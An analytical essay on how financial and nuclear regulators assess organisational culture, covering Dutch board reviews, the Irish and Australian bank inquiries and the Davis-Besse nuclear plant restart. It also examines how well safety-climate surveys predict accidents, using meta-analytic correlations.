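| Category | When change is needed | How DNB responds |
|---|---|---|
| Red | At short notice | Sets clear limits, takes formal action and applies pressure, because the board does not recognise its own risky behaviour |
| Orange | In the medium term | Explains what it expects, challenges the board's assumptions and follows up |
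| Green | Not in the medium term | Confirms the strengths and discusses how to keep them |

Orange is the hardest category to handle. An institution in this category has serious risks that have usually not yet caused major financial problems, so its directors can point to good results and question the need for concern.

In the feedback session, the team tells the board what it found and what it expects. DNB prefers this "challenging dialogue" to a long letter because it believes people change their behaviour more readily when they feel a problem than when they read an analysis of it. The sessions can be painful. Conley and colleagues heard of a director who reacted angrily to a report, though his institution had made the proposed changes within two years. In another case, the follow-up found little change and lasting resentment.

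DNB wants the board to take charge of the response. Mirea Raaijmakers, who edited the handbook, later said the team had told several large banks to stop letting their compliance or personnel departments run culture programmes, because the chief executive had to take responsibility for them.

More than half of the boards that DNB had reviewed by 2015 had serious problems with their culture. For example, the chief executive was too dominant, or the board made its real decisions informally, which made the official process meaningless. DNB mostly reviews boards where it expects problems, so the figure is weak evidence about Dutch boards in general.

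### An investment the board had ruled out

One of the handbook's anonymous cases concerns a small institution, part of a larger financial group, that had been making serious losses. Its investment strategy banned a class of shares because of heavy past losses. The board still approved a proposal that included those shares, probably hoping to raise profits.

The board hadn't involved risk and compliance officers early, and the risk analysis left out several major risks. The chief executive pushed the proposal through and obstructed further questions. DNB also noticed general optimism with no obvious basis. Nobody had analysed the previous year's disastrous results, and people probably assumed the parent company would help if things went wrong. The institution lost a substantial part of its capital on the investment.

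The case looks simpler in hindsight than it was, because a board's results depend on luck as well as care. But inspectors could have found much of what was wrong from documents before any loss. The strategy banned the shares, the risk officers became involved late, and the analysis was incomplete. The claim that the chief executive was too dominant depends more on judgement, and knowing how the investment turned out could easily have influenced that judgement.

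In another case, which involved no reported loss, traders at a large institution judged decisions mainly by their effect on profit or by whether they stayed within numerical risk limits. They didn't review their decisions afterwards, so the group never developed shared norms about which risks to take when the numbers were inconclusive. An ordinary inspection could have stopped after confirming that the traders obeyed the limits.

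DNB omits names and most details to protect the trust of the institutions it supervises. It also refused to let Conley and colleagues publish quotations from their interviews with its staff. Institutions may well be more candid as a result, but outsiders can't check whether DNB judged a particular board fairly.

### What DNB can enforce

The Financial Supervision Act requires banks to organise themselves so that their business operations are controlled and sound, but no Dutch law prescribes a bank's culture. Under European guidelines, non-executive directors should be ready and able to challenge executives. DNB reasons that it has to study how directors behave together to judge whether they meet this standard.

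This gives DNB firm grounds to examine a board but weaker grounds to order a particular change. A consultant told Conley and colleagues that DNB can't cite an article that forbids a dominant chief executive. It can still say that it considers the situation dangerous, keep coming back and press for change. According to the handbook, board members have lost their jobs in a number of cases because of DNB's supervision. Conley and colleagues also heard that DNB persuaded a dysfunctional chief executive to leave, and that he later thanked DNB because he had known he was wrong for the job.

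Persuasion may work partly because bankers fear stronger measures. DNB separately decides whether people are fit to become directors, and several bankers believed that culture reviews influence those decisions. One said that "every meeting with the DNB is part of my Fit and Proper" evaluation. DNB's staff denied any direct connection, though some admitted that concerns might reach other supervisors in the normal exchange of information. One staff member said that a review could in principle lead to a director being reassessed but never had.

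A lawyer who advises boards thought that much less would have changed without this perceived threat. An in-house lawyer objected that a supervisor that turns broad principles into its own unwritten rules escapes democratic control. The objection is a good one, because if directors can lose their careers over a culture finding, they should know the standard and have a way to contest it. A published rule on when DNB may use such findings would help, although it might also make directors more guarded in interviews.

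### Ireland's review of five banks

Ireland's central bank reviewed banks' culture after a scandal over tracker mortgages, home loans whose interest rate follows the European Central Bank's. Lenders had wrongly denied many customers these rates or charged them too much. By the time of the review, banks had paid about €580 million in redress and compensation. In *Why culture matters*, Derville Rowland, a senior official at the central bank, expected the final cost to exceed €1 billion, including the banks' own administrative costs.

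The central bank had already seen clues to the banks' culture during its investigation. Rowland's *Bad Apples or Bad Barrels?* mentions banks that took a narrowly legalistic approach, gave the investigation too few resources or offered too little compensation at first. These clues are useful because the banks had to choose between their customers' interests and their own money.

At the finance minister's formal request, the central bank then reviewed AIB, Bank of Ireland, permanent tsb, Ulster Bank and KBC. It worked with DNB over two months and combined the Dutch method with its own model for assessing risks to consumers. The team included specialists in conduct, governance and behavioural psychology. Central Bank of Ireland's *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018) reports that all five banks had taken steps to give customers more weight, but that all had further to go:

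- Executives at some banks had no shared understanding of what focusing on customers would require of them.
- Several executive teams were still "firefighting", as they had during the crisis, and left too little time for longer-term change.
- Some leaders occasionally fell back on a command-and-control style.
- Senior managers passed many operational decisions up to executives, which crowded the executives' agendas.
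- Many banks were overconfident that they could change, because they had survived the crisis.

The fourth finding is the easiest to act on. A bank can count how many routine decisions reach its executive committee and check a year later whether the number has fallen. The finding about overconfidence is harder to test, because a reviewer who met pessimistic executives might instead have reported a lack of belief in the programme.

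Each bank received its own findings and had to produce an action plan, which supervisors would follow up. The law limited what the central bank could disclose about individual firms, so the public learned only about general patterns. Customers couldn't tell which banks were furthest behind, and the better ones got no public credit. The central bank also asked for new legal powers, including conduct standards for staff and rules making clear which executive was responsible for what. At the time it could pursue individuals only if they had taken part in a firm's wrongdoing, and it wanted to pursue them directly for their own misconduct.

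The Financial Services Union (2018) complained that the review had not given frontline staff enough of a voice. The Irish Banking Culture Board's *IBCB Employee Survey 2018*, which covered the five banks, shows what employees could have added. Of the staff surveyed, 91% said that their colleagues acted honestly and ethically. But almost 15% had seen unethical behaviour rewarded, and 20% said it was difficult to advance without "flexing their ethical standards", which could worry a supervisor. The survey measures climate at one moment, so it can't show whether the review changed anything.

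### Australia's inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced an inquiry into governance, culture and accountability at Commonwealth Bank. Several incidents had damaged the bank's reputation, and it faced a lawsuit over repeated breaches of anti-money-laundering law. APRA appointed a panel of three: John Laker, who had chaired APRA until 2014; Jillian Broadbent, a company director; and Graeme Samuel, a professor at Monash Business School (APRA, 2018). Laker's time at APRA gave him expertise but made him a less than ideal judge of anything the regulator had missed.

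The panel published a progress report in February 2018 and its final report on 1 May. It found that the bank's continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of senior management, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). It also found that complacency ran from the top down and that the bank had become desensitised to its failings with customers. Bright Law's *APRA’s CBA Prudential Inquiry Final Report* quotes the panel's view that the problem was particularly clear in how the bank managed operational, compliance and conduct risks. The panel did not doubt the bank's financial strength or its staff's commitment to customers.

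If good profits make managers less alert, supervisors who wait for poor financial results will look at the wrong banks. APRA waited for a scandal before examining the bank's culture. It might have noticed the trouble earlier if it had asked how long the bank took to fix known compliance problems, since good profits can hide such delays.

APRA used two powers to make the bank respond. One was an enforceable undertaking, a written promise that APRA can legally accept on any matter within its functions. The bank had 60 days to agree a plan with APRA (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). The plan had to answer each of the panel's 35 recommendations (MinterEllison, *Final APRA report into CBA culture released*, 2018), give deadlines and name the executive responsible for each task. An independent reviewer, whom APRA had to approve, would report to it every three months.

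APRA also added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement. Unlike a fine, this left the money with the bank but restricted how the bank could use it. The addition cut the bank's main capital ratio by 0.27 percentage points, to 9.8%, and would stay until APRA was satisfied that the bank had addressed the recommendations, according to *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*. This gave executives a financial reason to finish the work without APRA having to prove in court that complacency was illegal.

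APRA reduced the capital addition in November 2020, and Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced the following year that it had completed the plan. By then the independent reviewer, the consultancy Promontory, had written thirteen reports. Matt Comyn, the chief executive, said that the bank still had to show that it could sustain the changes. He was right to treat that as a separate test. A reviewer can confirm that a bank has completed a task such as giving staff better tools for managing risk, but it can't tell whether managers have become less complacent until a profitable product starts to harm customers.

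APRA then asked 36 other large financial institutions to assess themselves against the panel's findings. This took little work from APRA and spread the lessons, but a complacent board is unlikely to notice its own failings. In later years APRA also surveyed employees of the companies it supervises about risk culture. The surveys let it compare companies without relying on each board's description of itself, which Britain's nuclear regulator can also do but the American one cannot.

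### Did the banks change?

DNB believes that Dutch institutions behaved differently after its reviews. By 2015 it had seen non-executive directors raise sensitive problems more directly and boards involve risk and compliance staff earlier. An outside consultancy also reported favourable views of the programme after consulting board members from nine institutions, among others. Those views show that some bankers respected the reviews, but they are much weaker evidence that the bankers behaved differently afterwards.

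De Nederlandsche Bank's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) covers 19 banks examined since 2015. Most had tried to improve how they made decisions, for instance by recording the opinions of risk and compliance staff or checking proposals against the bank's strategy. At around half, employees saw senior managers as role models.

Old habits also persisted. Senior managers at half of the banks did not reflect regularly enough and resorted to quick fixes, and about half of the banks did not involve risk and compliance staff enough. At one bank, risk management was officially a priority, but senior managers gave close attention only to commercial successes. They did not comment on deals that staff had blocked for good reasons, and employees concluded that winning business mattered more. DNB found such patterns most strongly at banks that viewed their own risk culture optimistically, which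 is another reason to be cautious about self-assessment.

These results come from DNB, which designed the reviews, chose the banks and judged their progress. They include no comparison with similar banks that DNB did not review. DNB itself says rising public expectations are another reason banks now attend to culture. Conley and colleagues concluded that the effect of the Dutch programme was "unproven", although one adviser had seen non-executive directors become much more active. Another thought that two large banks had changed, but possibly out of concern for their public image. The researchers interviewed only 25 people, and several bankers declined to take part without saying why, so the sample may have missed the most dissatisfied people.

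A supervisor could learn more about the effects of its reviews by reviewing banks in random order, some a few years before others, and comparing what happened to them. The Dutch supervisor would need a long time to learn much this way, because it does roughly ten reviews a year and there are few large banks. It could more easily return to each board after two years and use the same questions to reconstruct a more recent decision.

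### Supervisors who stepped back, and one that has not

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial companies treat customers and behave in markets, dropped a planned review of culture across several banks at the end of 2015. It said it could achieve more by dealing with banks individually and supporting other efforts to change them. This was reasonable, since DNB also thinks that good cultures differ from bank to bank. Some politicians suspected that the government wanted banks treated more gently, which the FCA denied. The decision meant that the public didn't get even general findings of the kind Ireland later published.

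British banks paid for a body that surveyed their staff, the Banking Standards Board, later renamed the Financial Services Culture Board. It closed in 2023. A voluntary body like this can compare banks only while enough of them pay for it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still holding conferences on reforming bank culture in 2018. Since 2025, US federal supervisors have shifted their focus towards material financial risk, meaning problems that could seriously damage a bank's finances. The change is meant to keep examiners from spending their time on procedures and paperwork while larger dangers grow. Its supporters can point to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The danger was visible in its accounts, but supervisors were slow to make the bank fix it.

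The same failure is also evidence for the opposing view, because that danger could become fatal only if managers ignored it. A strict test of financial harm would also make some of DNB's findings hard to use. The traders who never reviewed their decisions had no reported loss, and the board's purchase of banned shares might have met the test only once the money was at risk. An examiner could still raise such habits by explaining how they might lead to a large loss, but she would have to do so while the bank's results looked good.

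In July 2024 the European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published a draft guide on governance and risk culture that sets out what it expects from boards and from staff who control risk. DNB's method had already become part of European supervision, and nine of the 19 banks in DNB's 2023 account were foreign. The guide does not create new legal duties, so supervisors who want to compel a bank to change still have to connect its behaviour to an existing obligation, such as the requirement in EU law for robust governance.

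## What happens when a culture assessment follows an accident?

The Dutch central bank sometimes examines a company's board before the company has lost any money. A government can justify examining culture much more easily after an accident, and it may be able to keep a site closed until the company improves. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, did this at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that stayed shut for two years. Assessments of BP's US refineries, the railway company Norfolk Southern and a waste treatment plant at Hanford, in Washington State, produced recommendations instead. Davis-Besse offers the best evidence of the four on whether an assessment changes anything, because outsiders assessed the plant twice by the same method and the company repeated its own staff survey.

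### A top rating and a hole in the reactor

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant shut down on 16 February 2002 for refuelling. In early March, workers found a hole the size of an American football in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Coolant containing boric acid had been leaking through small cracks in a nozzle for a long time and had corroded the steel. The lid held, but the NRC later estimated that no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979.

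The NRC had rated Davis-Besse among the best plants in the country. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a briefing from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the agency, notes that officials presented this rating at a public meeting in April 2002, a month after workers found the hole. In March 2001 NRC inspectors had also reported that the plant properly identified and resolved its problems. By August 2002 the agency was refusing to let the plant restart until the company repaired its programmes for finding and fixing problems.

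Davis-Besse's good rating partly sustained itself, because it led to fewer inspections and so to fewer findings, which made the plant look good. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it considered the owner a good performer. The agency's own task force reported that the plant had received far fewer inspection hours in 1999 than other single-reactor plants in its region, and that inspector posts had been vacant.

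UCS goes further and suggests that the NRC gave the plant good grades because the agency did not have enough inspectors for another problem plant. Its evidence is either circumstantial or comes from unnamed insiders describing other plants. The simpler explanation, that inspectors neglected a plant they trusted, is enough to account for what happened.

### How culture became a condition of restarting

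A week after workers found the hole, the NRC sent the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), a letter confirming that the company had agreed it needed the agency's approval to restart, according to the Federal Register (2004). An NRC panel then wrote a checklist of what had to happen before the restart. Most of it concerned equipment and technical programmes, but item 4.b covered whether FENOC's efforts to improve its management and its staff's performance were working.

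No regulation required a good safety culture, so the NRC relied on a general quality rule that requires companies to act to prevent serious problems from recurring. FENOC had classed the damage as such a problem, and its investigations had covered management as well as the damaged metal. The NRC could therefore ask for evidence that management had changed without defining a good culture.

FENOC promised an outside evaluation of its safety culture as part of its restart plan. The assessment was technically voluntary, but the company could not run the plant until the NRC was satisfied.

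### What the assessors found in 2003

Consultants from Performance, Safety, and Health Associates visited the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for about two weeks in February 2003. They surveyed 661 of its 830 permanent staff, interviewed 88 people and observed more than 50 meetings and other activities. Their *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) concludes that five characteristics of a good safety culture, such as clear accountability for safety, were "not yet clearly evident".

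The assessment's details are more useful than its overall verdict. When people of different ranks met, senior people did most of the talking and others rarely challenged their assumptions. People exchanged more information when senior managers were absent. Senior managers told the consultants that they made the station managers' decisions for them because the station managers did not know how. The station managers presumably got little practice at making decisions as a result.

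Most employees felt able to report problems, but they were more worried that nobody would resolve them. The work schedule did not include what was needed to deal with more than 1,400 problem reports. An auditor who asked only whether people felt free to speak would have missed this, and might have recorded the growing number of reports as a success.

FENOC chose the people the consultants interviewed. The NRC (2004) called this a missed opportunity for independence, though it did not think the results had suffered. Its inspectors checked the consultants' work rather than assessing the culture themselves. Part of this check was interviewing 20 supervisors and managers and 39 randomly chosen employees, who told them broadly what the consultants had heard.

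The NRC found more to criticise in how FENOC assessed itself. The company took a simple average of its culture ratings, so minor results from elsewhere could have hidden a serious weakness in one department. FENOC replaced the averages with written judgements after inspectors objected. It also didn't enter the consultants' findings into its system for tracking corrections until the inspectors raised the matter.

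The inspectors noticed another problem in the programme for employees' concerns, which had received more than ten complaints that workers were being discouraged from writing problem reports. Staff investigated each complaint separately and substantiated none of them, but nobody asked what it meant that so many people had made the same complaint.

### Restarting after the answers got worse

FENOC surveyed its staff in March 2003 and again in November. The second time, staff in operations, plant engineering and quality assurance answered more negatively on several subjects, including whether production came before safety and whether problem reports led to action. Maintenance staff did too, to a lesser extent. The NRC left item 4.b open.

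The plant also had trouble with everyday operations. AP's *Nuclear plant inspection shows continued operator errors* describes a two-week inspection in December 2003 that found numerous mistakes, many of them also found in September. None was dangerous, but the official in charge said the company's corrections had not worked.

FENOC hired a team to find out why the survey answers had worsened. In the last week of December, the team interviewed everyone available from the affected departments. The NRC (2004) then ran six focus groups and interviewed a random quarter of the staff in four departments, with some people from the training department for comparison. Almost everyone talked about fatigue, because they had been working long hours and compulsory overtime since the shutdown began. Managers had also rearranged the operating crews without explaining why, and some staff had taken this as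 retaliation.

The inspectors heard less favourable views of management than they had in May 2003. They still recommended closing item 4.b, because they found no failures in the plant's performance that they could attribute to the decline and because the people they interviewed took safety seriously. NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), which followed on 8 March, concludes that FENOC had done enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the conditions behind the damage would not recur.

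The plant restarted after its survey results had worsened. The decision to restart is defensible because tired employees who resent their managers may still report a leak. But the checklist did not specify what survey result, if any, would keep the plant closed, so FENOC could not know in advance how much improvement was enough. Outsiders also could not easily tell whether the NRC had applied a consistent standard.

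The threat of closure probably made the company take the survey seriously. It interviewed whole departments between Christmas and New Year because some answers had become less positive, which few companies would otherwise do. The threat also gave employees a reason to be less candid, because negative answers could delay the restart their jobs depended on. Their answers still became less positive, which suggests that many of them were honest.

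The NRC kept some of its leverage after the restart by changing the plant's licence. Every year for five years, FENOC had to hire outsiders to assess its safety culture and three other areas. Under the NRC order, it had to name the assessors 90 days in advance and submit the results within 45 days of completion.

Two months after Davis-Besse restarted, the NRC (2004) told GAO that it did not assess the competence of a company's managers as part of safety culture and had no plans to. But managers' competence is hard to separate from safety culture. The agency's inspectors had just reported that managers at the plant did not always foresee how their decisions and comments would affect staff.

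### Assessments that disagreed

The first assessment under the order took place in November 2004. Sonja Haber, who had worked on the 2003 evaluation, led the team and used the same method. In FENOC's *Resubmittal of Redacted Organizational Safety Culture and Safety Conscious Work Environment Independent* (2005), her team concluded that the culture "had not significantly changed" since February 2003. The workforce's values and attitudes were generally the same or slightly worse.

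| Date | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Outside assessment | Five characteristics not yet clearly evident |
| March 2003 | Company survey | Starting point for later surveys |
| November 2003 | Company survey | More negative answers in several key departments |
| January–February 2004 | NRC interviews | Less favourable views of management than in May 2003 |
| October 2004 | Company survey | More negative again in key departments |
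| November 2004 | Outside assessment | No significant change since February 2003 |
| September–October 2005 | NRC focus groups | General improvement, with two departments still negative |

In early 2004 the NRC had said that FENOC's measures improved safety culture overall. Haber's team found little sign of this. The two may have used different starting points, because the team compared the plant with its condition in February 2003, after FENOC had replaced managers and begun other reforms.

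The company's annual report on its culture for 2004 also differed from the team's findings, and the team considered it generally less insightful. In 2003 FENOC's internal assessment had agreed closely with the consultants'. That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because FENOC had based its method partly on theirs, so both assessments could have made the same mistakes.

### What improved in 2005

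FENOC answered the 2004 assessment with a list of commitments, most of them about communication: meetings to explain its priorities, a campaign to remind staff how to raise concerns, and more time for managers to listen. Each commitment has a deadline. The list also includes two follow-up surveys, but it doesn't specify what results would count as success.

Managers made one commitment that was harder to satisfy with meetings. They undertook to show that safety mattered more than the schedule during a shutdown due in January 2005, when the plant's steam generators were to be inspected. When staff found leakage and trapped air affecting a pump that helps to cool the reactor, managers went ahead with a proper analysis and repair, knowing that this would prolong the shutdown.

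The NRC (2005) held 19 focus groups that autumn and reported that, for the first time since 2002, employees credited specific actions by managers with improving the culture. They often mentioned the January shutdown. They also described a middle manager who had challenged a more senior person's behaviour by saying, "We don't do that around here anymore."

A decision that costs the company money is better evidence of its priorities than a new policy. But not everyone was persuaded. In one of the two departments that remained negative, people said they were unwilling to write problem reports because nothing would be done about them. Some also said they had been told not to take problems to the site's vice president. FENOC's review did not substantiate either complaint, but the company still took steps to address them. In one department, several people said they had seen an act of retaliation.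 Many employees elsewhere were waiting to see whether managers would behave the same way during the next refuelling.

The NRC decided in September 2009 that FENOC had met the terms of the order. By then it had reviewed 20 independent assessments across the four areas, according to Nuclear Engineering International. FirstEnergy had also paid the NRC a fine of more than $5 million and paid $28 million under a settlement with the Department of Justice.

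### What the before-and-after data support

The Davis-Besse record gives fairly good evidence that employees' views of their managers improved between late 2004 and late 2005. The strain of the long shutdown can't fully explain the earlier decline, because the plant had been running for seven months when the October 2004 answers were worse again. The timing and the employees' own accounts both suggest that the improvement came from what managers did during the January 2005 shutdown. Managers had chosen that shutdown as a test in response to the assessment, so the assessment probably helped.

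The assessment's effect is harder to separate from everything else that was happening. The NRC had assigned an extra inspector to the site and kept a special panel in charge of oversight. FENOC had spent heavily on repairs and appointed new managers, and by 2005 some departments credited the improvement partly to having had the same managers for a while. Even without an assessment, managers might have prolonged the January shutdown for repairs because they knew the NRC was watching. Comparing the site with a similar plant that was inspected as closely but had no outside culture assessments would help settle this.

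The data are even weaker evidence of whether the reactor became safer. The NRC warned in its 2005 report that perceptions may not translate directly into performance. There is also no comparable assessment from before March 2002, so the baseline was measured after the plant's crisis. The figures therefore can't show that culture at Davis-Besse was worse than elsewhere while the corrosion was spreading.

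### The cases that ended in advice

The other three assessments did not decide whether a site could open. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of its refineries. The board investigates chemical accidents but cannot order companies to act. BP agreed and set up a panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state.

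The Baker panel concluded that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, whereas an explosion may follow years of neglected maintenance during which hardly anyone is hurt. For the same reason, it is difficult to judge what the panel achieved. BP could carry out every recommendation and reduce injuries further without making an explosion any less likely, so it needed to track other indicators, such as the number of overdue equipment inspections. The panel could recommend these indicators but could not require them.

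In 2023 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) assessed Norfolk Southern after one of the company's trains carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The FRA can enforce its safety rules with fines, which gives its advice more weight than the Baker panel's. But the railway kept running, so the FRA could not make a restart depend on its findings about culture. Serious derailments are also rare enough that a few years without one would not show that the assessment had worked.

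At Hanford, the US Department of Energy was building a plant to treat radioactive waste. In 2011, an independent federal board that oversees safety at the country's nuclear weapons sites recommended that the department improve the safety culture there. The board can require the department to respond to its recommendations but not to follow them. The department then assessed the project's culture several times. Repeated assessments can show whether employees' views are changing, as they did at Davis-Besse. But the plant was not yet treating waste, so nobody could check the results against its operating record. The department was also the customer and wanted the plant finished, so it was a less independent judge than the NRC.

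A regulator with the power to keep a site closed can insist on an explanation when results get worse, as the NRC did in 2004. But that power is temporary, and it becomes harder to use as the shutdown goes on. A railway that carries a large share of a region's freight would be much harder to close for two years than one power plant. For such companies, annual assessments under a licence may be more realistic than assessments as a condition for restarting.

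### How hindsight affects the findings

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias is a serious problem for assessments that follow an accident. The consultants at Davis-Besse read FENOC's investigations of the damage before they arrived. Among many more important points, they recorded that an operations handbook had no page numbers, some roads had no pedestrian walkways, and many employees couldn't recall the daily safety message. Staff saw the missing page numbers as a lack of attention to detail. An assessor at a plant with an undamaged reactor might not have mentioned them.

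The shutdown also caused some of the problems the assessment found. Employees said they had been working up to 72 hours a week for six months or more. The plant had suspended most of its training, and almost all the managers were new to their jobs. These were real problems in February 2003, midway through a long repair, but they can't explain why people had overlooked a leak several years earlier.

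One finding is less open to this objection. Managers at Davis-Besse thought the organisation valued attention to safety more than their staff thought it did, and the consultants had not typically seen this gap at other nuclear plants that used the same survey. The comparison shows that the gap was unusual, but it doesn't prove that the gap caused the damage.

Regulators could make more use of comparisons like this. They could remove the names from survey results and interview notes, mix them with material from similar sites that had no accident, and ask a second team to pick out the site with the weakest culture. If the second team could not, the first team's explanation of the accident would deserve much less confidence. Employees would mention the accident, so someone would have to edit the notes first. Records from before the accident, such as minutes and hazard reports, would be easier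 to use because the people who wrote them did not know it was coming.

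## Do culture assessments predict accidents?

Griffin and Curcuruto note that reviews of major accidents consistently identify features of management that contributed. But to find out whether a culture assessment could have given a warning, researchers have to measure culture at many workplaces, including ones that had no accident, and compare the results with accident records, preferably from the months after the assessment.

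Most research on this question uses staff surveys, which measure safety climate, so it doesn't show whether a full audit would predict accidents better. Surveys predict injuries, but weakly. There is some evidence that they also predict the lesser failures that can lead to a disaster, but very little that they predict disasters.

### How to read a correlation

A correlation describes how closely two measurements move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At zero, knowing one measurement doesn't help predict the other. If workplaces with a better climate have fewer accidents, the correlation is negative.

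Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measurements have in common. For a correlation of −0.39, that share is about 15%. The other 85% reflects other things, such as equipment, the type of work and luck. Even the 15% may not be an effect of climate, because something else could influence both measurements.

Suppose a regulator surveys 100 factories and finds a correlation of −0.39 between climate and accident rates. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 31 of the 50 factories with the worse climate would also be in the worse half for accidents, compared with 25 if she picked 50 at random. With a correlation of −0.24, it would be about 29. The survey would help her decide where to send inspectors first, but it would be a poor reason to fine anyone, since about 19 to 21 of the 50 factories would be in the better half for accidents.

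### Climate and injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis, combines the results of 90 studies of what predicts safe behaviour and accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), also a meta-analysis, covers only safety climate and injuries, and separates studies by whether the injuries happened before or after the survey.

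| Source | What it compares | Samples | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Group climate and accidents or injuries | 13 | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.48 to −0.29 (corrected) |
| Christian and colleagues | One person's view of climate and accidents or injuries | 27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.17 to −0.11 (corrected) |
| Beus and colleagues | Group climate and later injuries | 11 | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.07 (observed) |
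| Beus and colleagues | Injuries and later group climate | 10 | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.10 (observed) |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries and one person's later view of climate | 32 | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.19 to −0.11 (observed) |

The corrected figures estimate what researchers would have found with perfectly reliable measurements. Regulators have to use imperfect questionnaires, so the observed figures are a better guide to what they can expect.

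The average of a group's answers is more closely related to injuries than one person's answers are. Averaging removes some of the quirks of individual employees, and a single person has so few injuries that there is little to predict. This helps anyone assessing a company, because they need the average anyway.

The group results rest on small samples, though. The 13 samples behind the figure of −0.39 contain 421 groups, and one sample covers just eight Finnish wood-processing plants. Christian and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed articles, and journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. Beus and colleagues looked for unpublished studies too, which may partly explain why their figure is lower. They estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries ranges from −0.65 to 0.18 across settings, so in some settings a good climate may not predict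 fewer injuries.

Some questions predict injuries better than others. Employees' ratings of management's commitment to safety had a corrected correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and this held across settings. Workplaces with better ratings for safety procedures had slightly more injuries afterwards, but with only four samples this could easily be chance.

A third meta-analysis, which Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann published in 2011, pooled 203 samples and covered working conditions more broadly. A supportive environment, which includes safety climate, was the most consistently helpful condition, and physical risks and hazards were the most consistently harmful. The finding about hazards matters because many surveys ask employees how dangerous their job is. Roofers will report more danger and have more injuries than librarians, however well their employers behave. Beus and colleagues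 found that such questions inflate the measured relationship between survey results and injuries.

*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several of these meta-analyses when it calls safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. That is fair if "robust" means that studies repeatedly find the relationship, but the relationship is not strong.

### When one person supplies both answers

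Many studies ask the same employee about the climate at work and her own conduct. Someone in a good mood may give cheerful answers to both, and someone who wants to look responsible may praise the company's rules and claim to follow them. The two sets of answers will then correlate more strongly than the actual climate and conduct do, a problem researchers call same-source bias.

Christian and colleagues found that 92% of the outcomes in studies of individuals came from employees' own reports. Correlations can be inflated when the same people rate the climate and report the outcomes, so the researchers compared results based on self-reports with those based on official or medical records. Group climate had a correlation of −0.42 with recorded accidents and −0.21 with self-reported ones, though only two samples used self-reports. In studies of individuals, the correlation was also stronger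 for recorded accidents. Inflation from self-reports would produce the opposite pattern, so it probably doesn't explain the link between climate and accidents.

It could still explain part of the much larger correlation, about 0.5, between climate and safe behaviour. Of 31 samples of individuals, 30 relied on employees' descriptions of their own behaviour, which left only one sample to compare them with.

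The problem with official records is underreporting. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. A company whose staff are afraid to report injuries may therefore have a poor climate but few recorded injuries, which would make climate look like a weaker predictor than it is.

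### Injuries also change the climate

If a colleague loses a finger, people are likely to think less of their employer's approach to safety. A survey taken the following month will show a poor safety climate because of the injury. Many older studies compared survey results with injuries that happened before the survey, and presented the result as evidence that a good climate prevents injuries.

Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later group climate (−0.29) about as well as climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). The gap is too small to mean much given the wide intervals. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found a stronger link with injuries after the survey than with injuries before it, but it mixed individual and group results. The safest conclusion is that climate and injuries influence each other and that nobody knows which influence is stronger.

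Even when a survey comes before the accidents it predicts, something else may explain both the answers and the accidents. A factory with a badly designed machine may have injuries both this year and next, and employees surveyed in between may complain. Their answers would "predict" next year's injuries, although the machine caused both. A better study would test whether adding the survey results improves a forecast based on past injuries. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises a five-year study of hospital staff, which found that safe behaviour predicted the next year's accidents but climate did not.

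In the studies that Beus and colleagues examined, climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. The average period was about nine months, so a regulator relying on a three-year-old survey would have little evidence that it still predicted accidents.

### American nuclear plants

Disasters are too rare to correlate with survey results, so researchers in hazardous industries count smaller failures that might come before a disaster. Morrow and colleagues did this for 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those operating. Two of the three researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and one for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which owned the survey data.

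The survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site in the summer of 2010, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The response rate was 48%, below what the NRC expects when a troubled plant surveys its own staff. The table shows how the sites' average scores correlated with 11 measures of performance. Results marked "weak" could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
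|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Concerns that people at the site reported to the NRC | −0.21 (weak) | −0.36 |
| All inspection findings tagged with a cultural cause | −0.39 | −0.20 (weak) |
| Findings tagged "human performance" | −0.28 | −0.12 (weak) |
| Findings tagged "finding and fixing problems" | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Cross-cutting issues declared by the NRC | −0.23 (weak) | −0.26 |
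| Level of NRC oversight in the Action Matrix | −0.23 (weak) | −0.30 |
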